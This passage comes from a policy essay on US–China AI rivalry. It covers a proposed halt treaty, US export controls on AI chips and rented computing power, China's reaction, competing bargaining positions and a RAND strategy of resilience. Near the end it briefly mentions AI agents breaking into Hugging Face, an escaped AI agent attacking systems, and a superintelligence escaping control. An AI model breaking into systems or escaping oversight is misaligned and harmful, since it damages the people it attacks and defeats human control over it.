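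Critics also fear the power the treaty would give governments. Officials would track chips, monitor data centres and question scientists, and two governments would decide what everyone else could build. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, with little public oversight. That comparison favours the treaty if a company would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If superintelligence is much further away than they think, the treaty would create surveillance powers without preventing much.

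Scher and colleagues want chips kept in known places partly so that other countries can quickly disable them by force, and they hope this threat will deter cheating. They believe that members could shut down most data centres without much other damage. The threat might work against a small country, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. If either of those two cheated, the realistic penalty would be the end of the treaty and a return to the race. A government that expected war might also refuse to give its rival a list of its most valuable computing sites, or hide some chips as insurance.

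Finally, a halt would give up the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and allow specialised medical ones, but they concede that the world would lose useful abilities. If a 20-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved ten million lives a year, 200 million people would die, or 2.5% of a world population of eight billion. Weighing only these deaths against the risk of human extinction, the halt would be worthwhile only if it lowered that risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts future generations, but anyone who expects secret projects to defeat the treaty would doubt that it could achieve even that.

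## Chip export controls and the bargaining over who gains

The United States already limits China's computing power without a treaty. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it restricted their use of such chips in other countries. American officials defend these export controls as necessary to protect national security. Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, and suspect that American proposals on AI safety have the same purpose.

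### Licensed sales of older chips

Washington introduced the controls in 2022. President Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper family, which is two generations behind its best chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, set the terms in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a third party in the United States must test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The United States charges a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

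Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing restricted imports of the chip to encourage companies to use Chinese ones. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet allowed into the mainland. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days at realistic speeds, if one company could connect them all. Beijing apparently values independence from American suppliers enough to leave this much computing power idle.

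On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing's import restrictions were at least as much of an obstacle as a lack of demand.

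Trump has left his longer-term policy open. He told reporters on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but warned that China would then make its own (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In an interview that week, he suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

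### The rule on rented computing

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting computing power abroad. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out their computing power. Many companies assumed that it did not. Data centres for Chinese customers spread through Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

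BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. TechCrunch estimated that the limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s or H200s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

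At realistic speeds, 750 such chips would need about five months to match the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, and more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for modest models without a licence, but not enough for frontier ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing work, which makes it harder for a company to get around the limit by renting smaller amounts from several of them. The rule also covers access through an intermediary.

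The rule covers chips already abroad. Operators that serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it could still approve some rentals. Suppliers also need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

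According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on model weights, which nobody had enforced. The US government still has other ways to keep a model from foreigners, as its June order to Anthropic showed.

American lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to restrict rentals. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule banned these rentals all along. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether Washington might later reinterpret an AI agreement in the same way.

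The new rule both helps and hinders any future monitoring agreement. Suppliers must keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors of an AI agreement would want the same information, though China currently learns nothing about American data centres in return. But the rule also encourages Chinese companies to train models at home, on Chinese chips, where American inspectors would find it hardest to monitor them.

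### China's response

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of US law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries complained that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents, but neither specified which understandings.

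BIS released the rule two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the first official talks on AI safety, which it expected around the same time. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the presidents' meeting mentioned chips.

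Beijing then chose not to retaliate for the time being. China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls, then suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. On 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need these minerals, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium.

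The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explained that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027. But the suspension ends three weeks before foreign data centres must have their licences, so Beijing may have to decide on the minerals before it sees the rule's full effect.

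Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his role in the chip rule gives Chinese officials a reason for suspicion. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, and that Politico reported Bessent had pushed it through. He may see no contradiction between cooperating on accidents and competing over chips, but Chinese officials have to judge his intentions from both.

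### What each side wants from a deal

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants an agreement that limits China more than the United States. In a passage quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, he proposes agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants to tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and argues that this would not rule out cooperation on safety.

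The lead is meant to give Washington leverage. McGuire thinks China is less willing to cooperate because it now believes it can catch up. A larger gap might therefore persuade Beijing that it has more to gain from an agreement. That could happen if China's leaders feared an American breakthrough and the agreement would also limit American development. But a limit that fixed a large American lead in place would be even less attractive to them than one that fixed a small lead. A wider gap could therefore increase Beijing's interest in an agreement but make it less willing to accept the terms McGuire has in mind.

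MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any negotiation and want each side to take precautions because it considers them useful. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Both governments already wanted humans to keep that control, so they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander also think it is too early for the "red lines" on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation that the consultant Paul Triolo has suggested.

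Their approach avoids arguments about who has conceded more, but it can produce only precautions that each country would take on its own. If testing a model properly would put a company months behind a competitor, its government may want the other country's companies to accept the same delay. Without negotiating, neither government can make its restraint conditional on the other's.

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander agree that export controls should stay out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering China more powerful chips in return for restricting its open-weight models. Sheehan also opposes trading chips for safety measures.

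If Washington traded chips for safety tests, Beijing could relax the tests after the chips were delivered, and Washington could not take them back. Offering rented computing power would be safer, because the operator of a data centre in Malaysia could measure how much a Chinese company used and cut it off if Beijing broke its promise. BIS could still license such rentals under the November rule. It is unclear how much China would give for either chips or rented computing power, since it has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of its own market.

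Cai Cuihong of Fudan University rejects any framework that Washington alone defines, and official Chinese statements also stress equality. According to Chinese accounts cited by CNA, Trump and Xi agreed in September that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". McGuire's unequal limits would not meet that standard. An exchange of incident warnings could satisfy both him and Cai, because it would restrict neither country's AI and would require the same information from each.

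Other Chinese scholars doubt that better relations will change American policy on technology. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University described the Shenzhen meeting as the friendliest of the year, but told NDTV (*Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*) that it would not change Washington's basic choice of strategic competition. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic political pressure and struggles between government departments were driving the chip restrictions. WilmerHale also saw signs of a split within the American government. If Chen is right, China could not expect to ease the controls by cooperating more on safety.

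Trump may soon have less to offer China. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and members of both parties want to write export controls into law. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes several bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block licences for chip sales to China, and another that would ban renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. If such bills passed, a president could hardly promise Beijing chips in return for anything. That would protect the safety talks from the trade that Sheehan fears, but it would also confirm Zhu's view that China cannot change American policy by talking.

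The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location. This could help enforce a future AI agreement, since inspectors would need to know where the chips were. But if the United States imposed the feature on its own, Chinese buyers would have good reason to treat it as an American tracking device.

Trump, who earlier opposed regulation, now speaks more warmly of an agreement on AI. On 20 November, at the press conference where he discussed older chips, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them, so it is unclear whether they would restrain both countries equally.

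### The accusations and the public evidence

American complaints about smuggled chips rest partly on an account of closed testimony. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions from two House committees for almost 12 hours on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China but had not specified Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The Business Times reported that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of Nvidia's own chips. Meeks's narrower version is safer to rely on until the committees publish the transcript. Huang maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law.

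Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that two days before the hearing, Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, was still promising tighter controls only if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Neither Meeks's account nor Hassett's remark indicates how many chips were involved. A few hundred would make little difference to a frontier laboratory, but tens of thousands would matter.

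The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that China owes much of its apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, but this is difficult to check from outside. Chinese models might resemble American ones because their developers deliberately collected answers, or because the public web contains a lot of text that American models wrote.

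Better evidence would come from American companies' account records, which could show who sent the questions and how many. Investigators would also need to know what the Chinese developer did with the answers, and how much worse its model would have been without them. CNBC, as cited by Tao, reported that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. If most Chinese progress came from Chinese research, limits on distillation would do little to widen it.

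Bessent has also said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models are being used in cyberattacks. Reuters' report of his interview identifies no model, attack or victim. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 make the claim plausible, but they do not show that anyone has used the model in a real attack. Such an attack would not necessarily implicate China, since anyone can download the model. The best-documented attacks by AI agents in 2026 involved American models.

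China mainly accuses the United States of presenting containment as safety. Plenty of public evidence supports the claim of containment. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule is meant to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing technology "to threaten U.S. national security". Bessent openly wants American laboratories to stay ahead, and Amodei has called for both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions.

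The evidence that safety is merely a pretext is much weaker. American states have imposed safety laws on their own developers, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the power to slow their own companies down. But a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer a remedy that leaves China behind. MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington not to use the safety talks to limit the abilities of Chinese models. American officials would be more believable if they also proposed some precautions that restrict American companies as much as Chinese ones.

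### Managing without an agreement

There is a serious case against a deal on limits in both countries. Americans who distrust Beijing expect it to use negotiations to win relief from export controls, or to keep developing AI in secret while American companies hold back. Chinese sceptics can answer that any limit would preserve the American lead, and that Washington might tighten its chip controls regardless. Sceptics on either side may accept that AI is dangerous and still think a bad agreement would leave their country less able to protect itself.

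Bessent instead wants American companies to keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A stronger American model could find and repair weaknesses before a weaker Chinese one exploited them. The lead also gives American companies some time to slow down for safety without falling behind. Export controls support this strategy most directly, because they limit the computing power China could use to catch up.

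A lead offers much less protection against accidents in the leading country. It did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and companies that hurry to stay ahead may take less care. The controls could also eventually shorten the lead. Huang argues that they give Huawei, China's main chip designer, a protected home market where it can improve its products. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind". If he is right, the controls may hold China back through the years that matter most if AGI arrives soon. Huang's objection is stronger if AGI is decades away.

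Each country could also try to deter the other from causing harm by threatening to retaliate. Trade threats already work in a similar way. Chinese restrictions on mineral exports helped make Washington back down in 2025, and the possibility of new ones gives it a reason to be cautious about enforcing the chip rule. Deterrence can restrain a government that is considering an attack, but an escaped AI agent has not weighed the consequences for its country. A government might also punish the wrong country, since investigators may need days to identify the agent's owner, as they did in July.

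In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that combines deterrence with resilience. They argue that an all-out race comes from the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that such a race is itself dangerous for the United States. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep its options open however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

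The idea draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country can "ride out" a nuclear attack if enough of its forces survive to retaliate. Its leaders then have less reason to fire at the first warning, which may be false, and an enemy has less reason to strike first. Similarly, if American hospitals and power companies could keep working through an AI attack, officials could take a few days to find out whether a foreign government had ordered it.

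Resilience has a major advantage over the three tools for cooperation, because the United States can start building it without China's consent. It would also help against criminals and American accidents. Beijing could adopt the same strategy, and neither country would lose much if the other's hospitals became harder to attack. New weapons to counter Chinese military AI would be less reassuring, since Chinese officers might expect the United States to use them first.

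A strategy of resilience works only if the damage is survivable. It suits a world where AGI arrives gradually and a country that falls behind has time to respond. If the first superintelligence could quickly defeat every defence, or escape everyone's control, stronger networks might only delay the harm. Until then, resilience would still make an incident channel more useful, because a hospital that can keep treating patients during an attack has time to act on a warning from abroad.
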